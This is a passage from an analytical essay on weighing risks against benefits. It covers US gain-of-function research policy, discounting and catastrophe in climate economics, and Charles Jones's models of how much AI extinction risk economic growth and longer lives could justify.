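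Many virologists thought it was a mistake to demand a list of benefits in advance. In the National Academies' *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015), the microbiologist Ronald Atlas argued that the benefits of basic research often come by luck and after many years. He thought it was impossible to quantify them and compare them with the risks, because nobody can predict the breakthroughs.

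Atlas is right that a list of expected benefits will leave out some of the most valuable results. Before 2020, researchers working on the MERS coronavirus found a way to hold its spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells, in a stable shape. The Pfizer and Moderna COVID-19 vaccines later used the same technique. Few people could have predicted how soon the technique would matter, so a review that counted only the foreseeable uses of such work would have undervalued it.

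But the spike protein research also shows why unpredictability is a weak argument for dangerous experiments. That research could be done with an isolated protein, without creating a more dangerous virus. Safe basic research also produces lucky results, and money not spent on a risky experiment can fund more of it. The risky experiment should therefore be credited only with the extra chance of a breakthrough it offers over safe research. It is also possible to estimate the benefits of many projects together when the result of any one is hard to predict. Drug companies, for example, know that roughly one in ten drug candidates will succeed, even though nobody knows which ones.

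Even rough numbers would have clarified the dispute. Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated in 2014 that each year of work on dangerous, contagious flu viruses in one laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. At the low end, that meant about 2,000 expected deaths per year of work. Fouchier argued that his laboratory's precautions made the risk far smaller.

Flu kills up to 500,000 people a year, according to the working group. Suppose, for illustration, that a year's work in one laboratory has a 1% chance of a discovery that cuts those deaths by 1% for 20 years. That work would save 1,000 lives on average. If safer research with the same money had a 0.8% chance of the same result, the riskier work would save only 200 more. On Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate of the risk, it would kill ten times that many people on average. If the risk were a hundred times smaller,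 the extra lives saved would outnumber the deaths by ten to one.

In this example, counting the full 1,000 lives would not change either answer. Uncertainty about the benefit changes the acceptable risk fivefold, but estimates of the risk differ by much more. Better data on accidents would probably have done more to settle the question than a better forecast of discoveries.

### From case-by-case review to a ban

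The working group recommended an extra review for research likely to create a pathogen both highly contagious and highly harmful to people. It wanted reviewers to weigh risks against benefits but thought a strict calculation was probably impossible. It also concluded that some studies should not go ahead, and suggested ruling out certain experiments that would create a pathogen unlikely to arise in nature, because studying it would do little to protect anyone. CIDRAP's *NSABB finalizes GOF guidance; White House to weigh in* reports that the full board adopted the recommendations unanimously in May 2016, with minor edits.

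The White House issued guidance based on this approach in January 2017. That December, the Department of Health and Human Services adopted its own review framework and the government ended the funding pause. Under the framework, the small group of projects that went to review could be funded only if reviewers confirmed that the benefits justified the risks and that no safer method could answer the same question equally well.

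A policy published in May 2024 extended oversight to more pathogens and combined that oversight with the rules on research that others could misuse. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a policy to replace the 2024 one. About half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

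The United States Government (2026) issued the replacement policy on 20 July. It bans federal funding for research that is likely enough to produce any of seven outcomes, such as a more contagious pathogen or one that resists treatment, if the result could seriously harm society. NIH's director called the ban the first explicit prohibition in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Borderline projects need a full analysis of risks and benefits and a recommendation from a new independent board, which must make sure they fall outside the ban.

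One advantage of a ban is that scientists cannot get around it by promising larger benefits. But the new ban covers far more than possible pandemics, because it counts a rise in hospital admissions large enough to disrupt the health system as serious harm. It may also block benefits that have no substitute. Gryphon found that drug developers need to study resistance, and creating resistance to a useful treatment is one of the seven outcomes. The policy exempts the development of essential medical products, and a footnote adds that benefits to medicine should be weighed against the harm. Neither passage makes clear whether a resistance study would be allowed.

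Huxiu quotes Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, as saying the policy could be too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks it will discourage all research on infectious disease. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology would rather pay for safer laboratories and better training than take "the risk of prohibiting research", according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

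Purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, remains eligible for federal money unless it involves foreign countries or organizations on a restricted list. This fits Gryphon's view that computer work cannot cause a laboratory accident, but Casagrande warned that others could misuse the information. That danger has probably grown since 2016, as AI systems have become better at biological design. The White House plans to create a group to monitor the combination of AI and biology.

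The policy gave agencies until 18 October 2026 to set up the review board and until 17 November to issue guidance to research institutions. The institutions have until 16 January 2027 to create their own review committees. The 2025 suspension continues until the guidance and the review system are in place. Pandemic risk is a weak reason to delay the tuberculosis projects, because tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually cure it. The disease still kills more than a million people a year. Unless a project could make tuberculosis much harder to treat, stopping the project prevents little danger and may delay a useful treatment.

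## Discounting and extreme losses in climate policy

Two disagreements among climate economists also arise with AI. Economists can agree about the size of a future harm and still disagree about how much to spend on preventing it, because most of the harm will come long after the spending. They also disagree about how to treat a small chance of a disaster so large that it outweighs everything else in the calculation.

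### The Ramsey rule

Economists usually derive the discount rate from a rule that goes back to a 1928 paper by the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

discount rate = pure time preference + curvature × growth rate

The growth rate is the yearly growth in consumption per person. Curvature measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar if curvature is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if curvature is 2, as on the curve Jones uses. With a curvature of 2 and growth of 2%, an extra dollar loses about 4% of its value each year, before any pure time preference.

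The rule became famous through a dispute over the Stern Review, which the British government published in 2006. Nicholas Stern, the economist who led it, called for deep and immediate cuts in emissions. His team estimated that unchecked climate change would do as much harm as losing at least 5% of world output every year for ever, and perhaps 20%. The American economist William Nordhaus had long recommended modest cuts at first and steeper ones later. In *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2006) agreed that governments should make carbon emissions more expensive, but attributed Stern's urgency to an extremely low discount rate.

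The table shows what each economist's values imply for $1 million of harm in 100 years. The middle rows mix the two sets of values.

| Values | Pure time preference | Curvature | Growth | Discount rate | Present value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249,000 |
| Nordhaus's time preference, the rest from Stern | 1.5% | 1 | 1.3% | 2.8% | $63,000 |
| Stern's time preference, the rest from Nordhaus | 0.1% | 2 | 2% | 4.1% | $18,000 |
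| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4,700 |

Stern's values justify spending up to $249,000 today to prevent the harm, about 50 times as much as Nordhaus's. (Nordhaus's figures vary between publications. In *Discounting for climate change*, the philosopher Greaves lists Nordhaus's 2008 values as 1% for pure time preference and 5% overall.) Pure time preference accounts for only about a third of the gap between 1.4% and 5.5%, although it is the part people argue about most. A 2005 official French report gave future and present wellbeing equal weight and still arrived at a rate of 4%, based on the expectation that future people would be richer.

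### Ethics or markets

Stern thought it was wrong to count people's wellbeing for less because they will live later. He discounted future wellbeing by 0.1% a year only to account for the chance of human extinction, which works out to about 10% per century. Greaves gives the basic argument for impartiality, that the value of curing a headache cannot depend on which year it is. Pure time preference, or discounting wellbeing only because it comes later, can also favour an outcome that is worse for someone and better for nobody. If Sarah could live in this century or have a slightly better life in the next, and the choice would affect nobody else, a high enough rate favours the earlier, worse life.

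The opposing argument is that impartiality is too demanding. Most people think it is acceptable to care more about their own families than about strangers, and some economists extend this to their own generation. Kenneth Arrow calculated that under plausible conditions, a zero rate would require people to save more than two thirds of their income for descendants who would be richer than they are. In a similar example from Nordhaus, scientists discover that a quirk of the climate will cost 0.01% of world output every year from 2200 onwards. By his calculation, Stern's method would justify spending 15% of a year's world consumption, about $7 trillion, to fix it now. The sum is so large because, at Stern's rate of 0.1%, an endless series of equal yearly losses of wellbeing counts as much as 1,000 years of them at full weight, compared with 67 years at a rate of 1.5%.

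These examples are weaker objections than they look. A more curved utility function gives less weight to gains for the rich, so it also reduces the sacrifice, without treating later people as less important. And a person can believe that future wellbeing matters as much as present wellbeing without believing that anyone has a duty to maximize it.

Nordhaus wanted a rate consistent with what investments earn. If investments return 5.5% a year, a government could invest $4,700 now and give people $1 million in 100 years. Spending more than $4,700 now to prevent $1 million of harm to them would leave them worse off than investing the money. This argument holds only if somebody makes the investment and keeps it going for a century. Greaves points out that the two sides may be answering different questions. A rate like Stern's is used to test whether preventing the harm is better than consuming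 the money now, while the market return is used to test whether it is better than the best alternative investment, so a policy can pass one test and fail the other.

Market returns are also a poor guide when the harm would be large enough to change them. Stern (2014), in *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change Paper 2*, attributes errors in discounting partly to neglect of how large the damages could be. If climate change made consumption shrink by 1% a year, Nordhaus's values for curvature and pure time preference would give a discount rate of −0.5%, so later harms would count slightly more than present ones.

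### Declining rates and American policy

A government that doesn't know which discount rate is right should average the present values that the possible rates give, rather than the rates themselves. Suppose it thinks 1.4% and 5.5% are equally likely to be right. A million dollars of harm in 100 years is then worth either $249,000 or $4,700 today, which averages about $127,000. A constant rate of 2.1% gives the same figure, whereas the average rate of 3.45% gives only $34,000. The equivalent constant rate falls from 3.2% over 10 years to less than 1.8% over 200, because over long periods almost all the remaining value comes from the possibility that the low rate is right.

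This argument requires lasting uncertainty about rates. If a year of high rates usually followed a year of low ones, the errors would cancel and the equivalent rate would hardly fall. In *Should Governments Use a Declining Discount Rate in Project Analysis?*, Arrow, Cropper and colleagues, including Nordhaus, found the case for declining rates compelling. Goulder and Williams (2012), in *The Choice of Discount Rate for Climate Change Policy Evaluation*, think ethical and market rates should both decline. Britain and France already use declining rates.

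The United States briefly moved in the same direction. Under Circular A-4, its 2003 guide to assessing regulations, agencies should discount future effects at both 3% and 7%, and can add a lower positive rate when a rule affects future generations. The Biden administration's revision of November 2023 made 2% the central rate and supported declining rates for the distant future. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to restore the 2003 version (White House, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025), which still applies in 2026. The million dollars of harm is worth $138,000 at 2%, $52,000 at 3% and about $1,150 at 7%.

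Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, objects to both very high and very low discount rates. When he reviewed the 2023 draft for the government, he thought 7% was too high but suggested 3% as the default, with alternatives of 2% and 4% or 5%. He also warned that the shape of a declining schedule depends heavily on assumptions about future rates. US guidance for 2026 (Vought, 2026, *2026 Discount Rates for OMB Circular No. A-94*) sets a 2% rate for periods of 20 years or more, but only for decisions such as whether to lease or buy, and it explicitly excludes regulations.

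The choice of discount rate matters less for a catastrophe that AI might cause soon. A harm five years away keeps 93% of its weight at a rate of 1.4% and 71% at 7%. The rate matters much more for the centuries that would follow, whether they bring benefits or are lost to human extinction.

### When AI makes people richer

If AI makes people richer quickly, the Ramsey rule gives a much higher discount rate. Growth of 10% a year would raise Stern's rate from 1.4% to 10.1% and Nordhaus's from 5.5% to 21.5%. After 20 years of 2% growth, people consume about 1.5 times as much as before, and with a curvature of 2 an extra dollar is worth 45% as much to them as it was at the start. After 20 years of 10% growth, they consume 6.7 times as much, and an extra dollar is worth about 2% as much. Each further increase in forecast growth therefore justifies less additional risk than the one before.

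The rule is meant for small additions to consumption. To value a whole boom, an analyst has to add up the extra dollars one by one, giving the first ones a high value and the last ones a low value. Discounting the entire gain at the discount rate implied by the boom would undervalue the gain.

The standard calculation also treats everyone alive at a given time as equally rich. If AI enriched mainly the owners of technology companies, average consumption would rise fast, but an extra dollar would be worth as much as before to people whose incomes had not changed. Extra years of life also need separate treatment, and Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence discounts them directly.

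### Why extinction is different

At Nordhaus's values, a dollar lost in 100 years has only 0.5% of the weight of a dollar lost today, mainly because people will be richer then. But a person's death is no less bad because the person is rich. Only pure time preference reduces the weight of the wellbeing lost. At Nordhaus's rate of 1.5% a year, that wellbeing keeps 23% of its weight after a century, almost 50 times as much as the dollar does. At Stern's 0.1%, it keeps 90%. An analyst who puts a fixed money value on each life and discounts it like any other sum will therefore greatly understate the harm of a later extinction. Raising the value of a life as incomes grow corrects part of the error.

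The investment argument also fails for extinction, because nobody would be left to receive the compensation that a fund could pay for a loss such as a flooded house.

Greaves notes that the standard framework takes the number of people as given. It therefore cannot count the loss of generations who never exist, so the analyst has to choose between the person-affecting and impersonal views before discounting. The rate of pure time preference then determines how much the two views differ. Suppose population and wellbeing would stay constant and everyone now alive has 40 years left. On the impersonal view, immediate extinction is about 25 times as bad as the loss to people now alive if the rate is 0.1%, but only about 2.2 times as bad if it is 1.5%.

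Stern discounts future benefits because later people might not exist to enjoy them. If AI created a 1% yearly chance of extinction, his method would add a percentage point to the discount rate. That is reasonable for judging a new railway. But a decision about whether to accept the AI risk would count the danger twice if it used this higher rate and also multiplied future benefits by the chance of survival.

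### The dismal theorem

Martin Weitzman, another American economist, had favoured a discount rate of 6%, even higher than Nordhaus's. Yet he thought climate change might justify drastic action because of a small chance of total disaster. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he argued that this chance could easily matter more than discounting. His central result is known as the dismal theorem.

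Nobody has observed the Earth warming by 10 degrees, so scientists have to estimate both the likely warming and how far off that estimate might be. Because the second estimate is uncertain too, extreme warming is more likely than a simple bell curve would suggest. Such a distribution has a fat tail, meaning that the probability falls slowly as outcomes get worse. More data makes the tail thinner but never eliminates it.

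The other ingredient is diminishing marginal utility, which means that each further loss hurts more as people get poorer. On many standard utility curves, the harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. The table uses a curvature of 2 and the scale from the first section, on which the first doubling of consumption adds half a unit of wellbeing. Its probabilities are invented.

| Consumption falls to | Wellbeing lost | Chance with a thin tail | Expected loss | Chance with a fat tail | Expected loss |
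|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 1 | 1% | 0.010 | 1% | 0.010 |
| One quarter | 3 | 0.1% | 0.003 | 0.5% | 0.015 |
| One eighth | 7 | 0.01% | 0.0007 | 0.25% | 0.0175 |
| One sixteenth | 15 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 0.125% | 0.01875 |

With the thin tail, each row adds much less than the one above, so the total never exceeds 0.014, however many rows are added. The total grows without limit with the fat tail because each row adds slightly more than the one above, even though the chance of any disaster is only 2%. Society should then be willing to give up almost everything it has to reduce the danger, and no ordinary benefit could justify increasing it.

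Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, accepted that the choice of probability distribution matters greatly but concluded that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the harm can grow without limit. Unlimited harm is hard to believe on the person-affecting view, because at worst, poverty would kill everyone. People also accept small risks of death for modest sums, as the value of a statistical life shows, so they do not treat death as infinitely bad. If the worst possible loss in the example were about 1,000 units, the expected loss would be only 0.2.

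Limiting the loss makes the expected loss finite, but the result can depend on where the limit is set. In the example, raising the limit from 127 units to 1,023 increases the expected loss by less than half. If each row were three quarters as likely as the one above, instead of half, the same change would more than triple it. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to the technical details. That seems the right way to read the theorem. It is a good reason to distrust a cost-benefit analysis that leaves out the worst outcomes because they are unlikely, but it does not prove that every risk of catastrophe is unacceptable.

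The theorem adds little when experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 5%, since ordinary expected-value calculations already give such a risk great weight. It matters more when a company claims that a system is extremely safe. Suppose a developer calculates a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, but there is a 1% chance that its analysis is wrong and the real risk is 1%. The overall risk is then about one in 10,000, a hundred times the developer's estimate, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the analysis is wrong.

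### Extreme gains

A small chance of an enormous gain can dominate a calculation in the same way. Suppose a technology would probably leave life as it is but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making it 10,000 times better. Success is then worth about 11 times as much as ordinary life on average, and the break-even risk is 91%. If the chance of that gain is one in a million, the break-even risk is 1%. Nobody can tell such small probabilities apart by studying earlier technologies, so the result depends mostly on the forecaster's guess. When the possible gains and losses are both unlimited, the expected value may be undefined.

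Diminishing marginal utility can prevent large gains in consumption from outweighing extreme losses. If the utility curve has a curvature of 2, a thousandfold rise in consumption adds just under one unit of wellbeing, while a fall to a thousandth removes 999. Even unlimited wealth could add only one unit, so no gain in wealth, however large or likely, can outweigh a sufficiently bad loss. This result requires a curvature greater than 1. At Stern's value of exactly 1, a doubling of consumption adds as much wellbeing as a halving removes, and both gains and losses in wellbeing can grow without limit.

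Longer lives and larger populations do not lose value in the same way. If each year of healthy life is equally good, Bostrom's 35-fold gain in life expectancy keeps its full value. Some people who take the impersonal view would also count every additional happy person at full value. Economic growth alone cannot justify accepting a high risk from AI if curvature is above 1, so the strongest arguments for accepting one rely on longer lives or more people.

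### Several catastrophes at once

AI might also protect people from other dangers, for example by speeding up vaccine development or helping governments detect a planned attack. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) showed that estimating the value of preventing each disaster separately and adding the results can give a badly wrong answer. Even if preventing each of several catastrophes is worth more than it costs, society should not necessarily prevent them all.

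Suppose people would give up 50% of their consumption for ever to prevent either of two disasters, and preventing each one costs 37.5% of consumption. Each project is worth doing on its own. But once people have paid for the first, they are poorer now and can expect a richer future, so further protection for that future is worth less to them. With a curvature of 2, they would give up only 33% of their remaining consumption to prevent the second disaster, which is less than the cost. They should therefore prevent only one. The effect almost disappears when the disasters and costs are small.

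Martin and Pindyck applied their method to seven dangers: a deadly virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. According to Mapping Ignorance's *Which catastrophes should be averted?*, the best combination to prevent depends in a complex way on how patient and risk-averse people are, so there is no fixed list of the worst dangers for a government to work through.

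The benefit of AI's protection similarly depends on what else people do to reduce the same dangers. Suppose that other dangers create a 10% chance of extinction this century, that advanced AI would halve it, and that survival is all that matters. AI then breaks even if it has a 5.3% chance of causing extinction itself (1 − 0.90/0.95). If better vaccines and arms control would cut the risk from other dangers to 6% without advanced AI, halving that risk would lower it by only three percentage points, and the break-even risk from AI would fall to 3.1%.

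In Martin and Pindyck's model, preventing one disaster makes preventing the next less valuable, because people expect to be richer. If each disaster would kill everyone, preventing one instead makes preventing the next more valuable, because people are more likely to be alive to benefit. If AI had a 20% chance of causing extinction before it could protect anyone, its five-point reduction in other risks would be worth only four points. Making AI safer would therefore also increase the value of its protection against other risks.

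## Jones's model of growth against extinction risk

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones used two small models to work out how much extinction risk the benefits of AI can justify. In the first, a planner chooses how many years to use a dangerous AI. In the second, the planner makes a single decision about whether to use it, and AI can also lengthen people's lives. Jones made up the risk figures in the first model. He wanted to show which assumptions matter, not to settle whether to shut AI down.

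### When to stop

In the first model, a planner runs the AI for T years. During that time, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and each year carries a probability d of human extinction. The planner then switches the AI off, which ends both the growth and the risk. If humanity survives, it keeps the higher consumption permanently. To simplify the mathematics, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk occur at the start.

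If today's consumption is 1, consumption after T years of use is e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−dT). Let u(c) be the wellbeing that a person gets each year from consuming c, with death counting as zero. The planner chooses T to maximize

e^(−dT) × u(e^(gT))

The size of the population and the discount rate would multiply this whole expression, so neither affects the best choice of T.

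One more year of use raises consumption by a fraction g, which adds g × c × u′(c) to wellbeing, where u′(c) is the value of one more unit of consumption. It also brings a probability d of losing everything, at a cost of d × u(c). The planner should stop when the gain and the cost are equal, which happens when

u(c)/(c × u′(c)) = g/d

The left-hand side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. A life valued at $10 million with 40 years left is worth $250,000 a year. Jones puts American consumption at about $40,000 per person, so a year of life is now worth about six years of consumption. This ratio rises as people get richer, because their lives get better and each extra dollar matters less to them. The planner should use AI until the ratio reaches g/d, and should never start if the ratio is already higher.

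### The main case

In Jones's main case, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and brings a 1% yearly risk of extinction. The planner should therefore stop using AI once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, up from six today.

With logarithmic utility, which has a curvature of 1, the value of a year of life is 6 + ln(c), where c is consumption relative to today's. The value reaches 10 when c is e⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years at 10% growth. Humanity survives over that time with probability e^(−0.4), or 67%, so the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. Markus Academy's (2023) summary of a talk by Jones compares the 55-fold increase to all the growth of the past 2,000 years.

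A curvature of 2 gives a very different answer. Wellbeing is then 7 − 1/c, and the value of a year of life is 7c − 1. The planner stops when this value reaches 10, which happens after 4.5 years, when consumption is 11/7, or 1.57 times today's level. The total risk is 4.4%, which Jones rounds to 4%. With a curvature of 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years and accepts a risk of about 2%. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the pseudonymous writer harsimony (2024) puts people's measured curvature at around 1.5, which would give about eight years of use and a risk of 8%.

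If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/d is only 5, and the planner should never start using the AI, whatever the curvature of the utility function. Jones considers both risk figures reasonable. A planner with logarithmic utility who thought them equally likely would use the AI for about seven and a half years, at a total risk of about 11%.

The results also depend on the starting value of life. In his 2025 paper on safety spending, Jones uses a more recent consumption figure of $56,000, which makes a year of life worth about 4.5 years of consumption. With that value, logarithmic utility would justify 55 years of use and a 42% risk. The planner would also accept a yearly risk of 2% for five years.

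Rich and poor people would disagree about when to stop using AI. With a curvature of 2, someone who consumes half the American average would want to use it for more than 11 years, while someone who consumes twice the average would never start. The richer person already values a year of life at 13 years of consumption, which is above the limit of 10.

### If the growth forecast is wrong

Jones's first model holds growth constant at 10%, a deliberately generous assumption about AI. The table applies his formula to other growth rates, with the yearly risk still at 1% and a year of life initially worth six years of consumption. Only the 10% row comes from his paper.

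| Growth with AI | Years of use, logarithmic utility | Total risk | Years of use, curvature of 2 | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 7.5% | 20 | 18% | 2.6 | 2.6% |
| 10% | 40 | 33% | 4.5 | 4.4% |
| 15% | 60 | 45% | 5.5 | 5.4% |
| 20% | 70 | 50% | 5.5 | 5.3% |
| 30% | 80 | 55% | 5.0 | 4.8% |

Under logarithmic utility, the best period of use is 1/d − 6/g. With a yearly extinction risk of 1%, cutting growth from 10% to 7.5% halves this period from 40 years to 20, and cutting growth to 6% reduces it to zero. At 6% growth, the first year of use adds 6% to consumption and brings a 1% chance of losing lives worth six times consumption, so the gain and the loss cancel. Most of the growth forecasts discussed earlier are below 6%, so a planner who believed them would not accept a 1% yearly extinction risk for the sake of growth.

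With a curvature of 2, raising growth above about 15% hardly helps. People reach the level of consumption at which they should stop using AI sooner, so higher growth eventually shortens the period of use. No growth rate justifies a total risk above 5.4%, and forecasting 30% growth instead of 15% doesn't make a larger gamble acceptable. Overestimating growth can still lead the planner to start using AI when they shouldn't.

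A planner who could stop after any year could also correct a bad forecast. If growth turned out to be 5%, the planner would probably notice within a few years and could stop, having run a risk of a few per cent instead of 33%. Jones's simplification removes this safeguard because all the risk arrives at once.

### Longer lives

In Jones's second model, AI poses a single risk of extinction at the outset, and if humanity survives, the benefits last for ever. The planner cannot turn AI off later. The planner should accept any risk below 1 − V₀/V₁. This is the break-even formula from the first section, except that V₀ and V₁ are now the discounted wellbeing of everyone alive in each future year.

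Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately. AI may also halve the death rate, which raises life expectancy to 200. The table gives Jones's break-even risks.

| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
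|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

If utility is exactly logarithmic, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and points out that economists mostly use curvatures above 1.

Longer life justifies much more risk than extra consumption because a curvature above 1 limits the wellbeing that consumption can bring, but not the value of extra years. With a curvature of 2, the average American already has a wellbeing of 6 out of a possible 7. Ordinary growth without AI would raise the discounted average over the future to 6.5, so even infinite consumption could add only 0.5, which would justify a risk of about 7% (1 − 6.5/7). Jones discounts the future by 1% a year in addition to the death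 rate, so halving the death rate increases each person's discounted years ahead from 50 to about 67. That gain alone would justify a risk of 25%, and faster growth accounts for the rest of the 29%. Jones says that mortality and extinction are measured in the same units because both take years of life.

The break-even risk therefore depends much more on the medical forecast than on the economic one. The following figures are again new calculations with Jones's formula, for a curvature of 2 and an original break-even risk of 29%:

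- If AI raises growth to 5% instead of 10%, the break-even risk is 28%.
- If AI cuts yearly deaths from 1% to 0.75% instead of 0.5%, it is 17%.
- If deaths halve only after a delay of 20 years, the usual lag between a discovery and a treatment, it is 23%.
- If deaths fall only to 0.75% and only after 20 years, it is 13%.

The ceiling on wellbeing is uncertain. New products can improve life in ways that more money for existing goods cannot. A medieval king, for example, could not have bought antibiotics at any price. If AI's inventions immediately raised the ceiling from 7 to 8, infinite consumption without longer lives would justify an extinction risk of 19% instead of 7%. Economists have little evidence on how far a ceiling estimated from today's choices would apply to a world with very different goods.

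### Giving the future more weight

Giving more weight to the future makes Jones's planner more cautious if AI brings only consumption. With a curvature of 2, lowering the discount rate from 1% to −0.45% reduces the break-even risk for infinite consumption from 7.1% to 3.1%. The rate can be negative because Jones subtracts the birth rate from time preference. As the weight of the future grows without limit, the acceptable risk falls to zero, since an endless future is at stake and infinite consumption brings only a limited gain.

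If AI also halves deaths, the lower discount rate has the opposite effect and raises the break-even risk from 30% to 91%. Births stay constant in the model, so fewer deaths make the population grow permanently faster. After allowing for discounting, births and deaths, each future year counts 0.05% less than the previous year with AI, compared with 0.55% less without it. The future is therefore worth about eleven times as much with AI, which makes the break-even risk 1 − 1/11, or 91%.

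This result is fragile. If the death rate fell to 0.75% instead of 0.5%, the break-even risk would be 47%. The result also assumes that people who refuse AI will never live longer by other means. If ordinary medicine would halve the death rate in 50 years anyway, refusing AI would leave the later population about 22% smaller than it could have been, and the break-even risk would be about 22%. Jones argues that the general finding does not depend on faster population growth. In another of his examples, the same number of people are born every year and AI doubles their lifespan. A planner who did not discount the future would then accept a risk of up to 50%, which is still very high but far below 91%.

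### Growth without AI and the chance to pause

The first model assumes that the economy stops growing when the planner switches AI off. Tom Houlden, who commented on the paper, instead had the economy grow by 2% a year whenever AI is not in use, and spread the risk over time. With almost logarithmic utility, the best period of use fell from 37 years to 15. With a utility curvature of 2, the planner would no longer use AI at all. When people will get richer without AI, they give up less by refusing it and lose more if they go extinct.

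Houlden also let the planner pause before using AI, assuming that safety research would lower the yearly risk during the pause. In the first results, a pause was worthwhile only if curvature was low or the planner discounted the future slowly. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code, which had settled on choices that were better than similar ones but not the best overall. With the corrected code, pausing was worthwhile in more cases.

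A rough calculation with the same set-up shows how much a pause could be worth. Suppose AI would bring 30% growth, curvature is 2 and the planner discounts the future by 2% a year. The yearly risk starts at 1%, and each year of pausing cuts it by about a tenth. The best choice is then to wait about 14 years, which makes the expected gain from AI about 80% larger than if the planner started immediately. The wait is long because the planner can get nearly all the benefit of growth within a few years of starting, while extinction would destroy everything.

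### Larger populations and repeated gambles

harsimony accepts Jones's general approach but thinks it strange to assume that AI could double lifespans without affecting births. AI might help people raise more children, and some people would count conscious AI systems as part of the population. If AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, the acceptable risk in harsimony's version is 52%, compared with about 30% in Jones's original.

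Because Jones adds up everyone's wellbeing, doubling the population is as good as doubling the wellbeing of each person. harsimony tried two alternatives in which each additional person adds less value as the population grows. One lowered the acceptable risk to 36% and the other to 8%, so the value placed on extra people can change the acceptable risk as much as the curvature of utility does.

harsimony also asks what would happen to a society that used the same limit for several decisions in a row. If each new generation of AI carried a 29% risk and the society accepted four of them, it would have only about a one-in-four chance of surviving. Each gamble might be justified if its benefits were new each time. But a developer could not justify the second gamble by counting the longer lives that the first had already provided.

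Jones acknowledges another reason many people would be more cautious than his planner. In his model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's risk is the same. On the impersonal view, the 10% chance of extinction is much worse than the certain death of 10% of the population.

### Who makes the decision

In both of Jones's models, a single planner who cares equally about everyone makes the decision, an assumption harsimony calls "a big if". In practice, several companies and governments decide separately. A company keeps part of the profit from launching a system but bears only a small share of the harm if the system kills everyone. Jones raises this problem in his 2025 paper and suggests a tax on AI chips to fund safety research as one possible remedy.

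In a May 2026 speech, the Australian minister Andrew Leigh argued that markets and governments are both likely to spend too little on preventing extinction (Australian Treasury, 2026). Future generations cannot pay for their own protection, and a country that reduces the risk bears the cost while the whole world benefits. These incentives also make it harder for the planner to stop AI, because a country or company that switches off its own AI gives up the growth but still faces the risk from everyone else's.

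### Spending on safety

In the 2025 paper, Jones assumes that someone will build advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. An exaggerated forecast of AI's benefits does less harm here, because no one can use it to justify building the system. The forecast would instead raise the recommended spending on safety, since people would lose more if the system killed them.

Jones begins with Covid-19, which had a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Americans gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with it, though he doubts that this was the right amount. His main case for AI assumes a 1% chance of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. If only people now alive count, the optimal spending in his model is 15.8% of GDP a year.

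He then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year and was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations. It was zero in a third of them, typically because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases, even without counting future generations.

The recommendation to spend 15.8% of GDP each year for ten years looks too high on Jones's own figures. Halving a 1% extinction risk is worth at most $50,000 to a person whose life is valued at $10 million. American GDP is about $85,000 per person, so the spending would cost each person about $134,000 over the decade. The March 2025 version of the model seems to subtract only one year's spending, although the spending continues for ten.

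Spending 1% of GDP on safety is easier to defend, but whether it is worthwhile depends on the size of the risk. Over ten years it would cost $8,500 per person, which is worth paying if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 0.085 percentage points. Under Jones's assumptions about how effective safety spending is, it would achieve that reduction only if the original risk were above about 2.5%. The 1% risk Jones uses is below this threshold, but the 5% median from the survey of AI researchers is well above it. Jones also tries giving modest weight to future generations, which triples the value at stake and would lower the threshold to about 0.85%.

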